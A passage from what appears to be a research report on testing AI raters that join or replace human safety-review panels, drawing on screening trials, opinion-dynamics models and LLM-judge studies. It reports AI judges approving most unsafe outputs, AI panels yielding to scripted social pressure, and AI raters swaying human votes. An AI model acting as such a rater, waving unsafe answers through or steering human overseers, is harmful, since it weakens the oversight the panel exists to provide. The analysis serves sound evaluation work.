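Of the 220 women here, 85 had cancer, compared with about one in a hundred in ordinary screening. The readers may have been unusually alert, and they had no earlier mammograms to compare with, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to a screening service. The comparison between AI and human first opinions is more reliable, because the conditions were the same for both.

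Together with the London study, this shows that arbitration protects a panel from an AI rater that raises too many alarms, but can also remove the disagreements that would have made the rater useful. A company that sends AI flags to a human reviewer should therefore count the correct flags the reviewer dismisses as well as the false alarms.

### Waiting for the right answer

The main practical problem with the correctness view is that the right answer can take years to arrive. Neither GEMINI nor the German study had enough follow-up to count interval cancers. Both show that an AI reader found extra cancers, but not how many the arbiters dismissed or all the readers missed.

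A randomised Swedish trial, MASAI, does have this follow-up. Its AI system sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas for them, but had no vote of its own. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

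This is strong evidence that AI support can improve decisions without adding false alarms. But the last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the results appeared in January 2026. A company that replaces its AI rater every few months would have retired the tested version long before a trial like this ended. Even with almost 106,000 women, there were only about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

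Screening services can sometimes wait for evidence before changing their procedures. In November 2026 England began a trial called EDITH, which is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram. Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026) reports that the NHS will change its procedure only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as current practice. This standard is close to the correctness view, although it requires only that decisions get no worse.

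Many safety panels will never get such evidence, because the company can't observe what an answer it withheld would have done and may never hear of harm from one it released.

The company can still learn something by having experts examine the changed decisions at length, without telling them which panel made which decision. Unchanged decisions don't affect the change in accuracy, so if an AI rater changes 2% of 1,000 decisions, the experts need to examine only 20 answers. They should also check a sample of the AI flags that human reviewers dismissed, since those could include improvements the panel failed to make. This works well if the experts can establish the facts, for example by checking whether the instructions in an answer would produce a poison. If they can only give an opinion on whether the answer is acceptable, the company is again measuring agreement with people, though more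 careful people than those on its panel.

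## What happens when panel members see or discuss the AI's view

When panel members vote separately, replacing a person with an AI rater can change the panel's decision only in cases where the two would vote differently. This limit no longer holds once members can influence one another. Suppose A and B think an answer is safe, and C thinks it is unsafe but says little, so the panel releases it by two votes to one. An AI rater in C's place also votes "unsafe", but its fluent explanation persuades A to change sides, and the panel holds the answer back. An AI rater could match C's vote on every case and still change many decisions this way.

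The other limit, the share of cases on which A and B split, also fails, because A and B agreed about this answer until they heard from the AI rater. Contact between members can also weaken an AI rater's effect, as when the arbiters in the London screening study overruled correct AI recalls. To predict the effect, the company needs to know how far the other members move towards the AI rater's view and how far the AI rater moves towards theirs.

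### How opinions combine in a discussion

The statistician Morris DeGroot set out a simple model of this process in 1974. Each member starts with a numerical opinion, such as a safety score. In every round, each member replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, including their own. If wᵢⱼ is the weight that member i gives to member j, and each member's weights add up to 1, then

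new opinion of i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (current opinion of j)

*Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020), a survey of such models, describes this as iterative averaging. If every member influences every other, directly or through someone else, and gives some weight to their own opinion, the opinions converge on a single value:

consensus = s_A x_A + s_B x_B + s_C x_C

Here the x's are the opening opinions and the s's are the members' influences, which add up to 1. A member's influence depends on how much weight the others give them and on how influential those others are: sⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢwᵢⱼ.

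Suppose A, B and C start with scores of 75, 65 and 45, and the company releases answers that score at least 60. Each member weights their own score by 1/2 and each of the other two scores by 1/4. Each member then has an influence of 1/3 on the consensus, which is 61.7, so the company releases the answer.

An AI rater now replaces C and starts with the same score of 45. A and B give it the same weight they gave C, but it puts a weight of 3/4 on its own score and 1/8 on each of theirs. Its influence s satisfies s = (1 − s)/4 + 3s/4, so s = 1/2, which leaves A and B with 1/4 each. The consensus is 75/4 + 65/4 + 45/2 = 57.5, and the company holds the answer back. The table also includes an AI rater that never updates.

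| Scores of A, B and the third member | C | AI rater that moves less | AI rater that never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 75, 65, 45 | 75, 65, 45 | 75, 65, 45 |
| After one round | 65, 62.5, 57.5 | 65, 62.5, 51.3 | 65, 62.5, 45 |
| After two rounds | 62.5, 61.9, 60.6 | 60.9, 60.3, 54.4 | 59.4, 58.8, 45 |
| Eventual consensus | 61.7 | 57.5 | 45 |
| Third member's influence | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

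The AI rater that never moves ends up with all the influence, even though A and B each give it a weight of only 1/4. In every round, A and B move a little closer to its score of 45, and nothing moves them back. After five rounds, their average is still about 51. But the decision can change before the panel reaches a consensus. If the panel talks for one round and then averages its scores, the result is 61.7 with C and 59.6 with the AI rater that moves less.

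Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) point out in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* that real groups often keep disagreeing. The Friedkin-Johnsen model allows for this by letting members stay partly attached to their opening opinions. Suppose A and B each give half the weight to their opening score and half to the round's weighted average, while the AI rater stays fixed at 45. A and B then settle at about 68 and 62. A majority vote would release the answer, but a decision based on the mean of the three scores, 58.3, would hold it back.

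In both models, a member's influence depends on the weights and not on the opening scores, so a test that compares opening scores can't detect it. The consensus does always lie between the lowest and highest opening scores, so an AI rater that opens close to both A and B can't pull them far. But this limit depends on likeness to the members who remain, rather than to the person who left, and no score is close to both A and B when they disagree widely. The models also leave out arguments and new facts, which can lead a panel to a conclusion that none of its members started with.

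### Agents that keep to their own wording

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied the number of AI agents in a group and how readily the agents changed their views. Participants played a description game in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired them at random and showed everyone the same abstract figure, made of simple geometric shapes. Each partner described the figure in one sentence, then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. The human players earned more money for higher scores. They knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents were playing.

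The table shows consensus strength, which is the average similarity of the descriptions in the last round. It also shows whether people or agents moved further towards the other side's opening descriptions.

| Share of AI agents | People and agents | Consensus strength | Who moved further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 and 0 | 0.70 | |
| 12.5% | 21 and 3 | 0.75 | Agents, but not significantly |
| 33.3% | 16 and 8 | 0.53 | People |
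| 50% | 12 and 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 6 and 18 | 0.73 | People |

Chen and colleagues found that when a group included only a few agents, the agents adapted to the people and strengthened a consensus that people led. When agents made up a third or half of the group, neither side fully adapted and consensus weakened. When agents were the large majority, consensus was strong again, but the agents led it.

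Consensus was about equally strong at 12.5% and 75%, but its content was very different. The 12.5% group settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", and the 75% group on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". When asked afterwards, people in the 75% group also agreed less with their group's final description. Measuring only how similar the final descriptions were would not have revealed either difference.

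Chen and colleagues compared how often agents and people used each word that survived to the end, counting uses soon after the word first appeared. They adjusted for group size, so 50% would mean that agents and people contributed equally per head. When agents made up a third of the group, their adjusted share was 60.7%. They therefore contributed more per head than people did, but not necessarily most of the words.

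The agents' initial descriptions were much more alike than the people's, and the agents changed theirs less. To test whether this persistence mattered, Chen and colleagues ran two more groups in which a third of the members were agents. They told the agents in one group to keep their own wording and those in the other to adopt their partners'. They measured conceptual influence as the agents' contribution to the ideas in the final descriptions, divided by their contribution to the words. This ratio rose from 0.60 to 1.30 when the agents persisted and fell to 0.34 when they adopted their partners' wording. Because it is a ratio, some of the change could come from the agents' contribution to the words rather than to the ideas. Persistence also weakened the group's consensus by 9.6%.

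Conformity seems to have helped the agents too. After the game, people said they were more willing to adopt a description the closer it was to the group's average. They were less willing when they thought an AI agent had written it, except in the group with 75% agents. But people may have guessed "AI" partly because they disliked a description, so these answers don't prove that believing an AI wrote it put them off.

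These results are weak evidence about any particular proportion of agents. Each condition had only one group, so a difference between conditions could just be a difference between two groups. The 12.5% condition had only three agents, too few to establish that agents adapt when they are rare. All the agents came from one family of models, and a smaller model from that family kept its wording less consistently and had less conceptual influence.

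The game also differs from a rating panel. The players earned money by matching each other, there was no correct description, and they talked in changing pairs. A safety panel asks its members for their honest judgement, so members have less reason to conform. The finding most likely to carry over is that an AI system's influence depends on how firmly it keeps to its position, and a company can change that with a sentence in the prompt.

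### Changing decisions without a vote

An AI system can also influence a panel without giving a rating, which leaves nothing to compare with the human ratings. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 879 people in groups of three. Group members privately divided a budget among three charities at a time, discussed the split by text for five minutes, and then privately divided the budget again. Their final allocations helped determine how $7,200 of real money was shared out.

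One of the two experiments compared discussions without a facilitator with discussions led by an LLM. The LLM either mainly summarised what people had said or followed a list of principles for dealing with problems such as agreeing too early. Neither kind of facilitator significantly changed how much agreement increased during the discussion, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Yet the average final allocation to one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising facilitator and 5.5 points lower with the principles-based one than without a facilitator.

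Alpha can miss such a shift because it measures how closely members agree with one another. Suppose three people would have given a charity 40%, 38% and 36%, but after a facilitated discussion they give it 34%, 32% and 30%. The charity loses six percentage points, but the level of disagreement is unchanged.

Parisi and colleagues did not plan the analysis of individual charities in advance. Nine charities and two kinds of facilitator gave 18 comparisons, so a few shifts could have looked large by chance. But the two shifts above had p-values below 0.001, so they would remain significant after correcting for 18 tests. The finding that agreement did not change is less certain. Groups already agreed closely after talking in the first round, with a median of 91 out of 100, which left a facilitator little room to increase agreement.

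Parisi and colleagues suggest, based on the transcripts, that the facilitators made unusual proposals more prominent by repeating them. This resembles a mechanism in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), which extends the DeGroot model with an AI system that combines members' current beliefs into a signal and feeds it back to them. If the AI system keeps feeding back C's proposal, C gains influence even though the system has no opinion. The experiments didn't test this explanation, for example by stopping some facilitators from repeating proposals.

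An AI facilitator can also improve decisions. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing it. In 92 of the groups, an LLM summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and challenged early agreement, but it didn't know which candidate was best. All three members chose the best candidate in 52 of these groups (56.5%), compared with 15 of the 46 groups without the LLM (32.6%).

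Facilitated groups were also more likely to vote unanimously, and only unanimous votes could count as correct, so some of the gain may reflect more agreement rather than better judgement. But when the LLM addressed the whole group, members shared more of their private information about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 facts instead of 1.7. New information is a good reason to change one's mind. A company that only counted changed decisions couldn't distinguish this kind of influence from the kind that moved money between charities.

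### Agreement recorded after people have seen the AI rating

Many companies show an AI system's rating to human reviewers and ask them to check it. The reviewers' final ratings may then match the AI's because the reviewers followed it, so this agreement may not show how closely the AI rater resembles people.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how large this effect can be. They asked people to label 200 quotes from conversations about the COVID-19 pandemic in New York, using 20 labels such as "Family & Friends", which marks an influence on health decisions. Five people labelled each quote without help, and other groups of five labelled the same quotes after seeing GPT-4's suggestions. Without help, all five people applied 8% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When the software highlighted those labels in advance, all five applied 38%. A majority applied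 40% of them without help and between 81% and 87% with suggestions, depending on how the software presented them.

GPT-4's apparent performance rose just as sharply. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels against the human majority using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and wrongly added ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against people who hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 against people who had seen them as text. The suggestions also changed the panel's decisions. The majority applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes without help and to 19 with text suggestions.

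Some of the extra agreement could be an improvement, since a person working through 20 labels may overlook one that clearly applies. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent right answers to test this. They warn that inter-annotator agreement will rise whenever several people see the same suggestions, so a researcher who treats that rise as a sign of quality has to assume that the suggestions are better than the people's own judgement.

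The effect on recorded agreement is easy to calculate. Suppose an AI rater agrees with a person on a share a of cases before the person sees its verdict. When they differ, the person switches to the AI verdict a share k of the time. If the person never abandons a verdict they already shared with the AI rater, then

agreement afterwards = a + (1 − a)k

Two very different AI raters can therefore end up with the same recorded agreement:

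| | AI rater P | AI rater Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before exposure | 60% | 85% |
| Share of disagreements on which the person switches | 75% | 33% |
| Agreement after exposure | 90% | 90% |
| Share of the person's votes that change | 30% | 5% |

A company that stored only the final votes would see no difference between P and Q, although P changed six times as many of the person's votes.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) avoided this problem by recording people's answers both before and after they saw AI advice. In one task, people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from three AI systems. Their final answers matched the AI majority 83% of the time. When their first answer differed from the majority, they switched 40% of the time, which implies that roughly 72% of first answers already matched. About 11 of the 83 percentage points therefore came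 from people switching to the majority's answer after seeing the advice.

When panel members see the AI's rating before voting, recounting the stored votes without the AI rater's vote also becomes unreliable, because the recount detects less effect as the AI rater persuades more people. Suppose A and B would both have voted "safe" but switch to "unsafe" after seeing the AI rating. Deleting the AI rater's vote leaves two votes for "unsafe", so the recount finds no flip even though the AI rater changed the decision.

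To measure how similar the AI rater is to the panel, the company should use ratings that people give before they see the AI rater's view. It should also record the AI rating before the AI rater receives theirs, since an AI rater that adapts to people will look more like them afterwards. Even people's first ratings may not stay independent for long, because after a few hundred cases they may have learned how strict the AI rater is and begun to apply its standard themselves. It would be safer to have a separate group of people, who never see the AI ratings, judge a sample of the same cases.

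### Whether a human-like presentation increases influence

People might follow an AI rater more readily if it seems human. Seeming human differs from behavioural alignment, because a name and a face don't change the AI's ratings. Tsuchiya and Baba compared standard panels of three AI advisers with panels whose advisers had facial photographs, names and a conversational tone. Participants used the advice to predict a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date.

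| Task | Final agreement, standard | Final agreement, human-like | Switching, standard | Switching, human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 89% | 88% | 64% | 63% |
| Reoffending | 83% | 83% | 40% | 41% |
| Dating | 81% | 82% | 45% | 52% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only about 30 people per task in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the dating task, the data are compatible with anything from about 6 percentage points less switching to 20 points more. The group that saw human-like advisers was also recruited separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two presentations.

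Agreement among the AI advisers seemed to matter more than their appearance. In the income task, people who had first disagreed with the standard advisers switched 84% of the time when all three advisers agreed, compared with 44% when one dissented. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. But the advisers may have agreed more often on easy cases, where people had better reasons to switch. A panel member who sees three matching AI ratings may take them for three independent opinions, even if the systems share the same mistakes.

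Evidence on whether people discount views they believe come from AI is mixed. Schroeder and colleagues told some annotators that the suggested labels came from AI, and most of those labels still won a majority. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a different result from an experiment with 24 groups, each with three senior members and one junior member. In one condition, an AI system paraphrased the junior member's private messages and presented them to the group as its own. The senior members discounted these messages because they seemed non-human, and the junior members felt ignored. A person's view can therefore have less influence when it appears to come from an AI system. The two results may differ partly because following a suggested label is easier than giving way to a junior colleague in a discussion.

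An AI member's behaviour also matters when people don't know it is an AI. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, placed AI agents with ordinary names in three-member teams without telling the 905 human participants, who were poor at detecting them. Agents with a contrarian style made discussions worse and left people feeling less safe to speak up, while agents with a supportive style improved the discussions. Both kinds were disguised in the same way, so the disguise can't explain the difference. These outcomes describe the discussion rather than the team's decision, but people who feel less safe to speak up have less chance of persuading the rest of the team.

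### An experiment that would separate likeness from influence

An experimenter has to vary an AI rater's ratings and its influence separately to find out how much each contributes to the rater's effect. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) shows one way to control an AI system's opinion, which is to give an AI discussant a hidden preference and track how far people accept or resist its contributions. On a rating panel, the experimenter could instead give the AI rater the exact opinion of the person it replaces.

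A, B and C would first rate each case privately, and so would the AI rater. Different groups, assigned at random, would then discuss the case in one of three versions:

1. C takes part and argues for C's own rating.
2. The AI rater takes C's seat, but opens with C's rating and argues for that.
3. The AI rater takes C's seat and argues for its own rating.

In versions 1 and 2, the third member opens with the same rating, so any systematic difference in the decisions comes from how the AI rater argues, how firmly it holds its position and how people respond to it. Comparing versions 2 and 3 shows the effect of using the AI rater's own ratings. Every member would privately rate the case again after the discussion, which would show whether a decision changed because of the AI rater's vote or because A or B changed theirs. The experimenter should also run version 1 twice, with different people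 who gave the same opening ratings, to measure how often two human discussions of the same case end differently.

The likeness view predicts few extra changes in version 2, because the AI rater's opening ratings match C's perfectly. If many extra changes occur, testing the ratings alone could not have shown that the AI rater was safe for this panel. None of the experiments described above makes this comparison on a panel that rates cases.

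A company can run a simpler check during ordinary work. It asks people for a first rating on every case, shows them the AI rating on a random half, and then asks for a final rating on every case. If people change 12% of their ratings after seeing the AI rating and 2% when they reconsider without it, seeing the AI rating raises the rate of change by about 10 percentage points. This doesn't show whether the changes are improvements. If the company doesn't want this influence, it can count the first ratings as the votes, which restores the limit on flips but gives up any benefit from discussion.

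## Whether a test on one panel holds when the AI is deployed widely

A company that tests an AI rater on one panel will often want to use it on many others. If the rater is judged by how closely its ratings match those of humans, a good result should carry over, because it gives the same ratings on every panel. But if it is judged by its effect on the panel's decision, the result holds only for panels like the one tested. The difference matters most when one model fills several seats on a panel, or one seat on thousands of panels.

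### One model in two seats

On a majority panel of three, a single AI rater decides the outcome only when the two people split. If the company gives the same model a second seat, and the two copies always vote alike, they form a majority and the model decides every case, even though its agreement with each person hasn't changed.

Replacements X and Y show how much this can matter. Of the 100 cases, X differs from C on 10, all of them cases where A and B split, and Y differs from C on 40, all of them cases where A and B agree. Suppose that C sided with A and B whenever they agreed, and that the company now also gives B's seat to the model that replaced C.

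| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with C | 90% | 60% |
| Decisions changed with one seat | 10 | 0 |
| Decisions changed with two seats | 10 | 40 |

Y changed no decisions when it held one seat because A and B outvoted it, but with two seats it outvotes A. Once a model holds most of the seats, its flip rate is the share of cases on which it differs from the old panel's decision, which the company can calculate from the votes it already has. Agreement with the old decisions therefore gives the exact flip rate for two seats, although ranking X and Y by it gave the wrong order for one.

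Two copies of a model don't always vote alike. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five LLMs repeatedly judge whether medical responses met a criterion. Two runs of the same model gave different verdicts on 0 to 10% of responses, depending on the model and the wording of the criteria. If two copies sat on a panel of three, the remaining person would decide only the cases where the copies disagreed.

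### One leaning across many panels

Suppose an AI rater flips 2% of decisions, always from "hold back" to "release", and the original decisions were right. Over 100,000 cases, it causes 2,000 wrongful releases. Suppose instead that 100 people each handle 1,000 of those cases and also wrongly flip 2%, but half of them lean towards releasing answers and half towards holding them back. They also cause 2,000 errors, but 1,000 are wrongful releases and 1,000 are wrongly withheld answers. If a wrongful release does 10 units of harm and a wrongly withheld answer does 1, the AI rater's errors do 20,000 units of harm and the people's do 11,000.

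Real people's leanings would not cancel exactly. If a coin toss set the direction of each person's leaning, the net change would typically be about 200 decisions, a tenth of the change from the AI rater. The leanings would not cancel at all if everyone leaned the same way, perhaps because the same supervisor had trained them.

A small test also gives only a rough estimate of how many decisions the AI would change in wide deployment. Six flips in 300 cases give a flip rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. Over 100,000 cases, that interval corresponds to about 700 to 4,300 changed decisions.

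Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm across many institutions. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the concern in 2021. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises it as errors becoming perfectly correlated across institutions, so that having many decision-makers no longer adds any diversity. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still produce worse results overall than noisier, independent evaluators. So every company could run a sound test and choose the same AI rater without any of them detecting the worse overall results.

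Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, have since argued that the danger is smaller than critics suppose. Critics object that when firms share an algorithm, a job applicant rejected by one will be rejected by all. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people miss out either way. This reply applies to a conference with a limited number of places, but not to a safety panel, which can release every answer that passes its cutoff. An answer that the shared AI rater wrongly scores as safe could therefore pass on every panel that relies on that rater.

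Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm's faults may be easier to find and correct. This point carries over better to AI raters, because a company that discovers its rater's leaning can adjust one system instead of retraining 100 people. They take the loss of information more seriously, because a single algorithm can't combine the different information that several algorithms would use. They suggest that packaging several algorithms into one could solve this, but doubt that it is practical.

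### Different models with the same mistakes

Using models from different vendors, whether for two seats on one panel or across many panels, is a remedy only if the models make different mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), AI raters chose the better of two responses. A GPT, a Claude and a Grok model were each right on 91–93% of a general set of comparisons, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A correlation of 0 would mean unrelated errors, and 1 would mean that they always erred together.

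If two raters each err on a share p of cases, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two raters each err on 8% of cases. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.6% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 4.8% and they disagree on only 6.5%. A person who shares a panel with them therefore casts the deciding vote in about one case in 15, and can't correct the 4.8% on which both are wrong.

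Hossain and colleagues also express the correlation as an effective number of independent raters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three models, this is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The figure measures the independent information in the three votes and does not predict how accurate their majority will be. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60. A majority vote of the three models was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the 71% the models averaged individually.

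Some shared error is unavoidable because some cases are hard for everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on the baseline the researcher chooses and on which models and cases the researcher includes. Hossain and colleagues tried to adjust for difficulty by measuring how often a separate group of weaker models failed on each comparison. Across six leading models, the adjustment barely changed the average correlation between errors on the general comparisons and lowered it only from 0.42 to 0.38 on the safety ones. They did not measure the correlation between human raters' errors, so their results don't show that it would be lower.

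In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) asked 32 LLMs how sentences relate, such as whether one follows from another, using three sets of questions that 100 people had each labelled. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would estimate the split of human opinion as accurately as the 32 LLMs did. If one person's label has an average squared error of J, the average of m people's labels has an error of J/m, so an AI panel with an error of E is worth J/E people.

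On one set of questions, J was about 0.45 and E about 0.20, so the 32 LLMs were worth 2.3 people. On the other two sets they were worth 3.4 and 3.8, and on a separate test of toxic comments, a slightly different group of 32 was worth 1.5. Adding more models similar to the existing ones, however many, would not have raised the first three figures above 2.4, 3.7 and 4.0. A different measure, based on how varied the LLMs' errors were, gives between 2.8 and 6.5 people, which is still far below 32.

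*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that the votes of nine AI raters contained about as much information as two independent votes. All nine raters were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

A company can reduce the overlap between its models' errors by choosing the models as a group. When Hossain and colleagues paired a leading model with a weaker open-weight one (a model that anyone can download), the average correlation between their errors was only 0.07. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of raters, from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the general comparisons, the majority of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, while the GPT, Claude and Grok models by themselves reached 93.3%. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and could always make the panel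 both more accurate and more varied by swapping one or two of them for less accurate models.

### When AI raters agree with one another

A company might still take agreement among its AI raters as a sign that they are right. Han and Kim tested this in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. They identified the parts of a scoring rubric on which five LLMs disagreed most and had an LLM rewrite those parts without using any human labels.

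On news summaries, rewriting the disputed parts of the rubric raised Krippendorff's alpha among the five raters from 0.58 to 0.65, but their agreement with human experts showed no detectable change. Rewriting other parts instead left alpha almost unchanged, so the increase depended on which parts were rewritten. On the other two datasets, medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, neither kind of agreement rose enough to meet the study's criterion.

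Han and Kim suggest that an LLM rewriting an ambiguous rule may settle on a reading the human annotators didn't share. In the political science tasks, by contrast, Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague rule themselves, and agreement between people and LLMs rose. A company can therefore use disagreement among AI raters to find unclear rules, but people should decide what those rules mean.

A study of the Thai bar exam shows what a panel can lose when AI raters share one reading of a rule. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 LLMs scored the same 15 answers from 0 to 10. On ten ordinary answers, the examiners agreed with one another as closely as three leading LLMs did, with an alpha of 0.75 for each group.

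The examiners disagreed on the other five answers, most of all on three in which the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The grading rules didn't cover this case. One examiner gave these three answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 LLMs, 22 scored them close to the two lenient examiners, and none consistently scored them as the strict examiner did.

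If Claude replaces the strict examiner, alpha over all 15 answers doubles from 0.36 to 0.72. The panel looks more reliable only because it no longer includes the strict reading, and the average marks for the three disputed answers rise from about 5 to between 6 and 7.

Suppose a third of all examiners read the rule strictly, and a majority of three randomly chosen examiners decides whether such an answer passes. The answer fails on the 7 of every 27 panels, or 26%, where strict examiners are the majority. If a lenient AI rater fills one seat, the answer fails only when both people are strict, which happens 11% of the time. If the AI rater fills two seats, the answer never fails. Whether this is an improvement depends on which reading is right. We can't tell from three answers to one question how often such disputes arise, but a test that weighted every answer equally would mostly reflect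 the ordinary answers, on which everyone agreed.

### Separate limits for leniency and false alarms

Shared errors are more serious when they are all in the same direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed the second half of the user's last message from 50 health conversations and had four LLMs reply. A safe reply would acknowledge that something was missing or ask about it. Four AI raters and two independent clinicians judged a sample of 50 replies.

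The stricter clinician found 52% of the replies appropriate, and the other clinician 70%. The four AI raters approved between 66% and 84%. All four were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only one was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. Combining the AI raters didn't solve the problem, since the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four had approved. The size of the gap is uncertain because the sample was small and some of the shortened messages were still answerable.

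*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports a larger imbalance. The LLMs accepted more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. Suppose an AI rater with those rates judges 2,000 answers, 100 of them unsafe. It would be right on about 92% of the answers but would approve 75 of the 100 unsafe ones.

AI panels can also err in the other direction. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) showed six open-weight LLMs a message in which simulated colleagues gave the wrong verdict on an item, then took a majority vote of the models' verdicts. The panel wrongly flagged 100% of harmless items, up from 43% when the colleagues abstained. The share of harmful items it missed barely changed, from 6.3% to 7.7%. The models followed pressure to call an item unsafe much more readily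 than pressure to call it safe.

Majority voting corrects errors only when most members are right. The misleading message had raised the average model's false-alarm rate to 87.5%, so voting mostly discarded the few correct verdicts that remained. Hu and Qu used scripted messages and fairly small models, and newer OpenAI models varied widely in how far they resisted such messages, so the exact rates probably won't carry over to other panels. But a company that tested its AI raters one at a time would have missed the problem.

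A company needs one limit on the share of unsafe answers the panel releases and another on the share of safe answers it holds back. If unsafe answers are rare, a single limit on all changed decisions can allow the panel to release every one of them. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 answers are unsafe and the old panel held them all back. A 2% limit allows 2,000 changed decisions, so a new panel that released all 1,000 unsafe answers could still pass. If the company limited only unsafe releases, a panel that released nothing would pass.

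Both limits should apply to the panel's decisions, not just the AI rater's votes, because the voting rule can turn one kind of error into the other. In AICET's research, a majority vote of 14 AI raters reduced the maximum error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting an output whenever at least four of the 14 objected reduced it to 2.8%, according to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*. The same rule would increase errors if the AI raters raised too many false alarms.

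The company may also need separate results for each safety criterion. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, had three LLMs rate chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The LLMs' majority vote agreed well with the human consensus overall (kappa 0.74). Kappa was 0.97 for whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 for whether it encouraged or embellished a delusion. A company whose users often describe delusions would therefore have little reason to be reassured by a good overall result.

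### What each combination of results could mean

A company that measures both alignment and effect can find high or low alignment combined with a large or small effect. "High" alignment means the AI rater agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, as in a replacement test. A "large" effect means the decisions of a panel with the AI rater differ from those of a human panel clearly more often than two human panels' decisions differ from each other.

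| Alignment | Effect | What it could mean | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Small | The AI rater judges much as people do and may share their mistakes, or the test contained few close cases | How often its vote was decisive, and whether experts find errors in decisions on which everyone agreed |
| High | Large | Its few disagreements fall on close cases, or it changes other members' votes | The direction of the changes, expert review of the changed decisions, and people's ratings before they saw the AI rating |
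| Low | Small | People outvote or ignore it, so its errors do no harm and its good judgements do no good | What would happen with a second seat or a different voting rule, and whether the votes that people overruled were right |
| Low | Large | It is making many mistakes, or correcting mistakes that people share | Independent evidence of the right answers, before its votes count |

Low alignment with a small effect is the easiest combination to misread. Replacement Y showed it when filling one seat on the panel, but changed 40 decisions when filling two. The AI second reader in the London breast-screening study came close to it after arbitration, although some of the flagged cases that the arbiters dismissed were cancers.

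### A staged test before and after deployment

A sensible test begins by having the AI rate real cases without counting its ratings or showing them to the panel. The company can then calculate the AI's agreement with people on each criterion, and how many dangerous releases and false alarms the AI would cause if it held one seat or two, under every voting rule the company might adopt. If the company is considering several models, they should all rate the same cases so that it can see which models get the same ones wrong.

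Recorded ratings can't show how people respond to an AI colleague, so the next stage should assign a small random share of cases to panels where the AI rater has a vote. These panels should work exactly as they would after a full launch, with the same number of AI seats and the same shared messages. Hu and Qu likewise recommend testing each model both alone and with the context that the panel will share. Two separate human panels should judge each case in another random share, to measure how often they disagree. To protect users, someone outside the panel could check each answer before release, as long as the company records the panel's own decision first.

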